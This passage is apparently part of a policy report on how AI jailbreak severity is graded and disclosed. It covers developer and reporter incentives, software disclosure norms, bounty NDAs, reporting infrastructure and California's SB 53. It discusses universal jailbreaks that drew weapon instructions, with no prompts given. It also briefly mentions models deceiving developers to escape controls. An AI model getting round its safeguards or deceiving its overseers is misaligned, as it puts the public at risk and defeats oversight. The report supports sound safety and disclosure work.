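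Security teams can also use EPSS, a separate system that predicts how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that follow its predictions can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work that CVSS-based strategies require. EPSS draws on exploitation data from several security companies. Jailbreaks have no obvious equivalent, because evidence of their use is mostly in developers' private logs.

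A jailbreak's consequences also depend on what the model can do in a particular product. The same technique is far more serious against a model that controls a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot. Anthropic's four axes don't cover this difference, so a company that uses the model would have to work out its own risk. Resilient Cyber doubts that many will, because most organisations never adapted CVSS scores to their own systems.

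### The case for using it anyway

Developers and governments will always need some way to decide which jailbreaks to deal with first, because they can't expect to eliminate them all. Resilient Cyber describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof doesn't show how dangerous the remaining jailbreaks will be.

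A common scale would also make disagreements more specific. In June, one side said "narrow" and the other talked about a cyber weapon, and the public couldn't tell from either description what to test. If both had scored the finding, it would have been clear within a day that they disagreed mainly about uplift, and they could have argued about which flaws to use in a comparison. That would have been useful even if their scores had stayed far apart. A developer can also attach a response to each level of the scale. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

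Two changes would make the scale much more useful for checking claims of narrowness. Scorers should publish the baseline next to the level, including the models compared, the number of attempts and the help each model received. They should also publish the breadth score even when uplift is zero, so that readers can see whether anyone tested for breadth.

### Other schemes since July

Anthropic called its July document an early draft and asked for criticism. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar in style to CVSS, with grades for capability gain, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes, but it is unclear whether the Forum's proposal grew out of the Glasswing draft or is meant to replace it. OpenAI used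 its own jailbreak criteria when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. No government appears to have adopted Anthropic's scale or the Forum's.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guides, is developing an older competing scale, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8 by the summer. Besides jailbreaks, it covers problems such as poisoned training data and misaligned agents. Resilient Cyber argues that OWASP or a similar body should take over the scoring of jailbreaks, since people won't fully trust a scale that AI developers maintain for their own products. The author isn't neutral, since he is a founding member of the OWASP project, but its founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

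If all three schemes remain in use, a developer could quote whichever gives the lowest rating. The schemes' sponsors could find out how serious that problem is by having the same outside raters score the same 20 jailbreak reports under each scheme. This would also show how often raters disagree when they use the same scheme, which nobody seems to have measured for jailbreaks.

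## Who gains from understating or overstating the scope?

Most of the people who have publicly judged the scope of a jailbreak had something to gain from the answer, including developers, the researchers who report jailbreaks to them and the officials who act on the reports. Errors that come from money or politics tend to go in the same direction each time, while accidental disagreement between raters makes some grades too high and others too low.

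### What developers gain from "narrow"

The most obvious gain for a developer that calls a vulnerability narrow is that it can keep selling the model. In June 2026 Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to list its shares. Herrera and Nolan describe the export controls as an existential threat to the company. Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and added that the same standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. That may be true, but the argument depends on the jailbreak being narrow.

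Developers can also protect their reputation by understating the scope. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers like to boast of withstanding outside red teams, which makes a universal jailbreak embarrassing to acknowledge. The safeguards were also one of Fable 5's selling points, and Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* describes them as core features of the launch.

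Developers can also gain by making a model sound powerful. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it wrote that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. It also wrote that Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model, offers no such unique offensive capabilities. Both statements can be true only if Fable 5's safeguards work, so praising the underlying model gives a company more reason to play down each jailbreak.

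Developers can easily act on these incentives because they grade the reports themselves. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, people who enter the biology and chemistry bounty programmes can't see the rubric, and a flaw that one developer puts in its top category might barely interest another. This doesn't prove bias, because developers would also contest severity if reporters often exaggerated it, and both writers report jailbreaks themselves. Independently regrading the same reports could settle the matter, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

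### Liability and unanswered reports

A developer that writes down how dangerous a flaw is may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that such a record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". This gives a developer a reason to skip the variant search and avoid learning how far a flaw extends. Not knowing does not fully protect the developer, though, because courts generally also consider what a careful company would have discovered when they decide negligence cases.

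There is some evidence that developers worry about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill that would limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, but it backed away after a public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against the bill from the start. None of this shows that a developer has ignored a jailbreak report for legal reasons.

The best-documented case of an ignored report involves xAI. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company a universal jailbreak, at the address its bounty rules give for problems with models. The email included screenshots of several very harmful answers, one of them a redacted guide to building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Fear of liability could explain this, but so could an understaffed safety team, as he and Gleave acknowledge. xAI's silence left the public without any idea of the flaw's scope, though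 the company never called it narrow.

### Why a developer might admit to more

Understating a flaw's scope is risky if somebody can expose it. Suppose a developer would lose $50 million by pausing a model to investigate, and $500 million in business if it called the flaw narrow and an outsider proved otherwise. The developer would gain financially from understating the scope only if the chance of exposure were below 10%. Developers therefore have more reason to be candid about models that capable outsiders are testing.

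Seeming dismissive in June may have hurt Anthropic. The source who complained to Axios that the company had dismissed the jailbreak as isolated also said that the shutdown would otherwise never have happened. The source was defending a controversial decision after the fact, so this is weak evidence that a different response would have prevented the shutdown.

Some developers publish findings that make them look bad. OpenAI acknowledged UK AISI's repeated universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts that the company also revised an earlier rating of its chemical and biological risk for the worse.

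Anthropic has also let outsiders review its risk reports. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report and then published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's text (METR, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review of the August report. Anthropic did neither, and its comments led to minor edits but did not change their conclusions. METR also tested Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could edit METR's summary of those tests, and METR approved the final version (METR, 2026).

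A developer's power to veto reviews makes favourable ones harder to interpret, even if the developer never uses it. Readers who see ten mild reviews can't tell whether the developer blocked an eleventh. A critical review that appears despite a veto is better evidence of candour.

### A speed-up of just under two

METR's later work on the August risk report shows how much an outsider's assessment can change after seeing internal data. The work concerned how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause.

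In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

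METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thinks it's plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate, so it wasn't false. But it left out the uncertainty, which mattered a lot because speed-ups of 1.97 and 2.03 are practically the same but fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A developer can similarly call a jailbreak narrow without mentioning how close it came to a more serious category.

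Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The data on unreleased models made that argument hard to defend. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though Brinsa reports that a figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. According to Mowshowitz, the team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so it is unlikely that their expectations biased them toward finding it.

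Readers still can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. The public therefore has to trust METR, which is better than having to trust Anthropic, since METR isn't selling the models. But METR needs developers to keep giving it access, which would tend to make it lenient, so its criticism is more credible than its praise.

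### What reporters gain from "universal"

Bounty programmes usually pay more for broader jailbreaks, which gives researchers a reason to exaggerate. A good contest makes this hard. In OpenAI's biology bounty, for example, a prompt either gets the model to answer all five questions or fails. Researchers can exaggerate far more easily when they choose their own examples and post them online. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some frustrated researchers publish flaws to get attention, to retaliate or to force a quick fix, and claiming broad scope helps with any of these.

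Security vendors can profit from alarming numbers. 0DIN, for example, markets a scanner and announced 11 jailbreaks of Fable 5 without defining success. Errors can also inflate counts. If a tester makes 300,000 attempts and an automated grader wrongly counts 0.1% of the failures as successes, the results will include about 300 false jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests. The team had every apparent success judged a second time to catch such errors.

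Amazon had conflicting interests. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money from a recall. But it also develops its own AI models, which could gain customers if a competitor's were withdrawn, and it sells cloud services to governments, which gave it a reason to appear vigilant. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about other companies' models too, which suggests that he wasn't trying to single out Anthropic. We can't tell whether any of these interests affected how Amazon described the jailbreak. The motives of the five other companies that called officials are even harder to assess, because Axios didn't name them.

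People who thought the jailbreak was minor also had interests at stake. Kahn reports that the open letter's signatories included employees of Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom and Google. Many security workers wanted Fable 5 back for their own work, and Google would have to meet the same standard with its own models. Moussouris's company sells help with managing vulnerability reports, so she has an interest in keeping such work free of export controls. But according to her biography at Luta Security, she also sits on an advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

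### Governments with a grievance

The Trump administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months before Fable 5 came out. Herrera and Nolan write that Sacks accused the company of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. The Pentagon then wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they couldn't agree, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

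The NSA was reportedly already pushing for emergency export controls before the launch, so a jailbreak that released a "cyber weapon" was convenient for officials who wanted them. But those officials may have wanted controls because they knew what Mythos could do, in which case their view of the jailbreak was at least informed.

Officials' incentives also changed quickly. By the end of June the government was letting Fable 5 back on the market, and it would have looked foolish if the safeguards were still weak. CAISI's praise for those safeguards, which reached the public through Anthropic, came when both sides wanted the dispute over.

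An unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris, the outside reviewer, as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her might have inflamed tensions. Her politics don't affect whether Fable 5 fixed the code, but Anthropic could have avoided the objection by letting the government help choose the reviewer.

### What software records show

Software security has far more data on severity disputes, but it doesn't help much in identifying who exaggerates. VulnCheck, a security company, looked at the US government's vulnerability database when it contained 120,000 flaws with CVSS version 3 scores. Almost 25,000 had scores from both the standards agency NIST and a vendor. The two scores differed for about 14,000 of these, or 56%.

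Disagreement is common, but the 56% figure doesn't show which side scored higher. If the differences were random, vendors would have given the lower score in roughly 7,000 cases. A count of 12,000 would suggest that vendors play down flaws in their own products, though they might also know about protections that NIST's analysts had missed.

In individual cases, too, an outsider who sees only a low severity score can't tell why the vendor chose it. Eclypsium's *The Subjective Nature of a CVSS Score* discusses a vendor that, in the writer's view, scored its own flaw too low. It offers three possible explanations: a typing error, ignorance of what attackers can now do, or a deliberate attempt to play the flaw down.

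The evidence on inflated reports is weaker. SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Study finds CVE security scores flawed, with third unsubstantiated* (2025) describes a review in which Aram Hovsepyan concluded that nearly a third of the entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws may be unsubstantiated. An unsubstantiated entry may describe a real but poorly documented flaw, so it isn't necessarily exaggerated.

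### How to reduce the bias

The simplest remedy is to have the grading done by people who have no stake in the result and are chosen by someone other than the developer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to oversee the company, can request an external review of the company's risk reports. It had not requested one for the August report when Mowshowitz commented on that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

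Independent graders could also measure the bias directly. Suppose a panel regrades 100 old jailbreak reports without seeing the developer's grades, and disagrees with 20 of them. If the developer has no bias, its grade should be lower than the panel's in about ten of the 20. If its grade is lower in 16 or more, bias is a much better explanation than luck, which would produce that result only about 0.6% of the time. If reporters had to propose a grade when they submitted a jailbreak, the panel could test them for exaggeration in the same way.

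Published criteria also help, especially if they predate the case they are used to judge. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want rubrics detailed enough for an outside expert to check whether a report qualifies. Anthropic published its draft severity scale only after it had described Amazon's finding as minor. The scale supports that verdict if Anthropic's account is right. Amazon helped draft the scale, which is some protection against a self-serving rule. The next serious jailbreak will be a fairer test of the scale, because the drafters can't have known about it.

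Criteria still leave room for judgment, as the inconsistent CVSS ratings show, so reporters need a way to appeal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent expert hear appeals. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to include the overrides in published statistics, which would make routine undergrading of jailbreaks visible.

Both sides should also write down numerical predictions before anyone runs the tests. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anyone can measure how far that forecast was from METR's estimate of about two times, which isn't possible with a word like "narrow". In June, Anthropic and the Commerce Department could each have predicted how many of 20 difficult flaws Fable 5 would repair on request. If Anthropic had said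 two and the department 15, a result of 14 would have shown that Anthropic was badly wrong. A third party would need to choose the flaws and keep them secret until both predictions were in, so that the developer couldn't run the test privately before making its prediction.

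## Which disclosure rules from software security work for AI models?

Software companies also have reasons to play down flaws in their products, and security researchers spent decades working out a procedure that makes this harder. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, the vendor gets a limited time to fix it, and then the details become public. Several of these steps would help expose a false claim that a jailbreak is narrow, but most channels for reporting jailbreaks leave them out.

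### How it works for software

Two international standards describe how vendors should handle vulnerability reports. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the investigation and repair in between. After acknowledging a report, the vendor verifies it. As Security Boulevard (2021) explains, this includes working out which products the flaw affects, how severe it is and its root cause. The vendor then develops and releases a fix, and publishes an advisory so that users know which versions to replace.

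A reporter who makes no progress with a vendor, or who finds a flaw that affects several vendors, can go to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has taken such reports since 1988. CERT/CC checks the report and, if it accepts the case, contacts the vendor and sets an embargo, an agreed period before publication that is typically 45 days. During the embargo, it helps the vendor test patches and warns companies that build the faulty code into their own products. The vendor and the reporter see a draft a week or two before publication. The flaw usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue so that everyone can refer to it the same way.

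Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes the details of a flaw after 45 days, even if the vendor ignores the report or has no patch. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires something difficult, such as changing a technical standard.

Project Zero, Google's team that looks for security flaws, gives vendors 90 days to patch a flaw before it publishes the details. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor that releases a patch in that time gets another 30 days for users to install it, so the details of a flaw patched on day 47 come out on day 77. If the vendor has no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes anyway, unless a patch is due within another 14 days. When attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

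### The steps that expose a false claim

Suppose a researcher finds that a malformed picture lets an attacker take over a photo app, and the app's maker replies that only version 4.2 has the flaw. The maker has to put that in its advisory, so anyone can test the claim by opening the same picture in version 4.1. If the faulty code came from a shared library, CERT/CC also sends the report to other companies that use the library, and one of them may reply that its product has the flaw too, which would refute the maker's claim before anything became public. After publication, researchers can study the patch for flaws it didn't fix.

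These checks work because people other than the vendor carry them out. CERT/CC often notifies companies whose products turn out not to be vulnerable, so it can learn which products lack a flaw as well as which have it. It also copies vendors' statements verbatim into its public notes, even when they contradict its own analysis. If it had handled Amazon's finding about Fable 5 this way, the public could have read an independent description of the flaw and Anthropic's objections in the same note.

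None of this guarantees a thorough search, because everyone involved might test only the reported flaw. Project Zero's counts of variants show how often attackers find something that a fix missed.

### Does the threat of publication speed up fixes?

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a planner who chooses how long a vendor has before a vulnerability is published. In the model, the length of this period affects both how fast the vendor produces a patch and how good the patch is, so a body like CERT/CC could in theory influence vendors by setting it.

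The best-known evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which found that vendors released patches faster when a flaw became public. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that disclosure "greatly accelerated" patches.

The effect is hard to measure because people don't choose at random which flaws to publish. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyses the same team's data, which covers 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to fix the publicly disclosed flaws. The blogger suggests that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and that vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blogger estimates that patches take about 35% longer when a flaw stays private,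 with estimates of about 90% for the least severe flaws and 13% for the most severe.

Those percentages are weakly supported, because the blogger admits that the model fits the data very poorly, and a revised version gave 63% instead of 35%. The blogger may also have read the result backwards. This type of model estimates the rate at which patches appear, so a positive coefficient for private reporting would normally mean that privately reported flaws get patched sooner. The original paper is therefore better evidence than the reanalysis, but it describes how software vendors behaved more than 20 years ago.

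Telling several vendors about the same flaw may matter too. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found that how quickly a vendor patches a flaw depends partly on which other vendors share it, including vendors in different markets.

For hosted AI models, a narrow fix may be a bigger problem than a slow one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both fixed reported flaws within days or weeks, but a developer might block the reported prompt and little else, and a tight deadline could encourage this. Publication seems more useful for letting outsiders check a fix than for hurrying the developer.

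### Where models differ from software

The list of affected versions is harder to write for a model than for an app. Users can look up an app's version number, but a hosted model's name doesn't identify one fixed system. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

When a developer updates a hosted model, outsiders also lose access to the old version. They can no longer rerun the original jailbreak, so they can't check what the developer claimed about the old system. With the photo app, anyone who kept a copy of version 4.1 can still test it years later. A model developer could keep the old version running for a few approved testers. Anthropic must have done something like this for CAISI, which tested Fable 5's safeguards from both before and after the fix.

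A developer may dismiss a genuine report because the jailbreak happened to fail when tested. If a jailbreak works 20% of the time and the developer tries it three times, all three attempts will fail 51% of the time (0.8³). Reports therefore need to include the number of attempts and successes, and the developer needs to make at least as many attempts as the reporter did before rejecting a report.

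A large exercise at the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference shows that this is feasible. According to Longpre and colleagues, participants received documents describing what a model was meant to do and had to submit statistically valid reports of where it fell short. An independent panel settled disputes. In much the same way, participants could be given a developer's claim that a vulnerability is narrow and try to refute it.

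It is also harder to tell when a jailbreak has been fixed. The malformed picture either still works against the patched photo app or doesn't, but a classifier blocks some share of attempts. The developer and the reporter should agree at the start on what will count as a fix, such as 300 new variants of the jailbreak all failing. They should also agree on a date when the reporter may publish even if the fix falls short. Otherwise the developer could extend the embargo indefinitely by continuing to work on the problem.

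Disclosure rules from software security help most with techniques that work on several companies' models. ISO/IEC (2018) notes that coordination is especially important when a flaw affects multiple vendors, and CERT/CC has long experience of such cases. But while an engineer can often look up which products contain a faulty library, finding out which models a jailbreak works on requires testing it, so a coordinator would have to run a transfer test or warn every developer.

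Warning every developer increases the risk of a leak. If 12 developers receive a working prompt and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 11%. The coordinator could reduce this risk by first sending a general description of the technique, then sending the prompt only to developers who need it to test their models.

Publication is the hardest step to carry over from software security. A software exploit becomes less useful as people install the patch. But after a developer fixes its model, a published jailbreak prompt might still work on another company's model, or on a downloadable model that nobody can update, and readers could adapt it to get past the fix. Some of the answers a jailbreak produces, such as instructions for a chemical weapon, never become safe to publish.

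Developers of hosted models can update the model for everyone at once, so they don't need extra time for users to install a patch. That removes the main reason for Project Zero's additional 30 days. Other developers may still need time if the technique works on their models too.

Project Zero is trying a policy of announcing that a flaw has been reported before publishing its technical details, which might suit jailbreaks better than full publication. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). If Amazon had reported its Fable 5 finding on 10 June under this rule, the public would have known that the report existed by about 17 June. Anthropic's fix went live on 1 July, so the details would have followed 30 days later, on 31 July.

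For a jailbreak, the developer could publish the type of technique, the systems tested, the number of variants tried and how many worked, but share the prompts and harmful answers only with vetted testers. The public couldn't rerun the tests, but UK AISI or a rival developer could do so and contradict the developer's claim if it was wrong.

An early notice without details could cause needless alarm. Willis hopes that the existence of software flaws no longer surprises or alarms people, but US officials' reaction to Fable 5 suggests that the existence of jailbreaks still surprises or alarms them.

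### What reporters may tell other people

Whether a researcher can publicly contradict a developer depends largely on how they reported the jailbreak. The bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Barton-Cooper and Gleave compare the main reporting channels, and the table draws mostly on their August 2026 account.

| Channel | Telling other developers | Telling governments | Telling the public |
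|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for biological, chemical and similar weapons | Legally unclear without consent | Needs the developer's consent | Needs the developer's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's cyber programme on HackerOne | Allowed | No NDA prevents it | Allowed after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which exclude jailbreaks | No NDA prevents it | No NDA prevents it | No NDA prevents it, but it may be unsafe |
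| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies share with one another | No route for outside reporters | No route for outside reporters |
| CERT/CC | CERT/CC can notify them | CERT/CC can notify some agencies | CERT/CC normally publishes, and the reporter may too |

Confidentiality has a legitimate purpose, since a powerful jailbreak can do harm if it becomes public before a fix. But OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and Anthropic's covers even flaws that the company has resolved. If a developer announces that a jailbreak works on one request, and the person who reported it knows of 50 others, that person would need the developer's permission to correct the announcement under terms like these.

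NDAs also affect who takes part. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". In an online discussion of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, someone interested in the work wrote that signing was "a lot to ask". If NDAs keep skilled people away, a bounty that finds no universal jailbreak is weaker evidence that none exists.

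Anthropic's cyber programme is much closer to coordinated disclosure. Anyone can submit a jailbreak, and reporters are explicitly free to send it to other affected companies. But the programme covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and it doesn't pay. Anthropic currently pays researchers only if they keep their findings confidential. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that researchers without a well-paid, legitimate channel might sell jailbreaks on the black market.

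They think pressure from the US government led Anthropic to open the cyber programme, since the company kept its rules for biological and chemical jailbreaks closed. The timing makes that plausible, but another possible reason is that a prompt that reveals how to make a weapon may be more dangerous to circulate than one that finds flaws in code, because people can fix the code.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) accept reports of conventional security problems but exclude jailbreaks. At Google, users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form about illegal content. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the thumbs-down and got no acknowledgement, and Google states that the form doesn't guarantee any action. Neither option has a place to describe the method behind the answer, so Google doesn't learn how many other bad answers the same technique could produce.

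The Frontier Model Forum arranged an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. Companies may be sharing privately, but the Forum had not published how much its members use the agreement when Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked it to. An outside researcher can't tell whether a report to one member reached the others.

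### Proposals for better reporting

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, grew out of a 2024 workshop. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, participants wanted standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes at AI developers, and better infrastructure for sharing findings. A standard report could help a lot in testing claims of narrowness if it listed which other requests, wordings and models the reporter had tried, and how often each attempt worked.

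Some of the same researchers had earlier called for legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. Looking for jailbreaks generally breaks a developer's usage rules, so a tester risks losing an account or even being sued. Many software companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules of a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these promises may not cover jailbreak research, because many programmes exclude jailbreaks.

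Developers would give up little by offering researchers safe harbour from lawsuits. Protecting researchers from account bans is harder to justify, because bans also stop attackers, and any attacker can claim to be a researcher. Developers could instead give registered testers separate accounts that don't get banned.

FLARE-AI is a website that attempts to provide the shared infrastructure. A reporter answers between six and about 30 questions, gets a standard machine-readable report, and chooses where to send it. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on the design. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a researcher a day or more.

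The FLARE-AI site can send reports to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate the disclosure of software flaws. CERT/CC staff can then review a report and contact the affected developers. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project and directs threat analysis at the institute that runs CERT/CC, says that someone who finds a problem in one model usually isn't checking whether other vendors have the same weakness. With FLARE-AI, the reporter can alert those vendors without relying on the first developer to do it.

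When Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It also doesn't test anything, so a reporter can tick a box saying how widespread a flaw seems, but somebody still has to run the jailbreak on the other models.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do more of this work. It would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked, and grade each report by a common standard. It would then notify all the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help the reporter publish and would pay them a bounty from money contributed by developers. It would also publish figures on how often people found jailbreaks in each model, how severe the jailbreaks were and how long they took to fix.

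If the clearinghouse had access to every major model, it could run the transfer test itself, so developers would no longer be the only ones to judge how far a jailbreak extends. A developer that disliked its grades could stop funding it, which could compromise its independence. Fixed contributions agreed several years in advance would reduce that risk.

### Objections

Google doubts that disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google's position is that fixing problems with a model's content "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers to collect feedback inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples, as Peng and colleagues' filter did in tests.

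UK AISI found new universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 after each round of fixes, which gives Google's view some support. But if fixes take a long time, the embargo should be longer, which CERT/CC already allows for difficult cases. A report is also useful before any fix exists because it helps the developer and governments judge how dangerous the model is. Google's own Project Zero publishes flaws in other companies' products after 90 days, even if those companies haven't fixed them.

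A more serious objection is that criminals and spies would want to steal a central collection of working jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger and designed FLARE-AI not to store reports by default. A clearinghouse would have to store them, because it would need the prompts to grade reports and retest fixes. It could limit the damage from a theft by deleting the harmful answers and keeping the prompts offline, but some risk would remain.

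A clearinghouse could also receive more reports than it can handle. Participants at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which runs the catalogue of software flaws, said AI tools are already increasing the number of reports that people have to check. CERT/CC turns down some valid reports because the flaws aren't severe enough or it lacks the staff. Jailbreaks would probably make this problem worse, since anyone can reword one prompt hundreds of ways in minutes.

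Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports could flood FLARE-AI, and suggested software that recognises similar ones. The duplicates are worth keeping. If 200 people independently report versions of the same technique, and between them they have used it on 40 kinds of request and six models, they have already done much of a variant search. The clearinghouse would only need to group the reports by technique, check a sample, and compare the results with what the developer said about the jailbreak's scope.

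## What can regulators require developers to show?

An independent clearinghouse could check developers' claims only if developers cooperated. Governments can compel cooperation, and several have passed laws covering the largest AI developers. Most of these laws, though, give officials a developer's account of a problem but no power to test it. A developer could comply with nearly all of these laws while honestly but wrongly calling a jailbreak narrow.

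### California's rules on incidents and statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it excludes equally capable models trained with fewer. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

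A jailbreak rarely counts as a critical safety incident. The definition includes models that deceive their developer to escape the developer's controls, but otherwise it requires actual harm. For most misuse, that harm must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways.

| What happens | Must the developer report it? |
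|---|---|
| A researcher uses a universal jailbreak to get instructions for a biological weapon, and nobody acts on them | No, because nobody is harmed |
| An attacker acts on expert-level instructions like these and seriously injures 60 people | Yes |
| A hacker directs a jailbroken model step by step and causes $2 billion in damage | Probably not, because a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
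| A jailbroken AI agent carries out the same attack on its own | Yes |

Amazon's researchers harmed nobody, so Anthropic would not have had to report their finding about Fable 5. When a developer must report an incident, it only has to give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The form has no place for variants or other affected models, and the law doesn't let the office test anything.

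Earlier versions of the bill went further. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final law sets it at $1 million per violation. Another Assembly analysis describes a draft that required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

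California's rule on false statements is more useful for checking a claim of narrowness. Developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Suppose a developer announced that a biology jailbreak worked on one question, when its own tests had shown the jailbreak worked on fifty. The state's attorney general could sue and demand the test records during the lawsuit.

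But the rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that tried a dozen variants without success and then called the jailbreak narrow would probably be exempt even if the claim was wrong. A court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to make the claim without searching for variants. The rule may also not cover claims about jailbreaks that only help human hackers, since the law's definition of catastrophic risk mostly excludes those.

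The law also sets a stricter baseline for uplift than Anthropic's draft severity scale. It doesn't count information as contributing to catastrophic risk if people can get it in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not another company's AI model. Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5, that weaker models could find the same flaws, would not qualify for this exemption.

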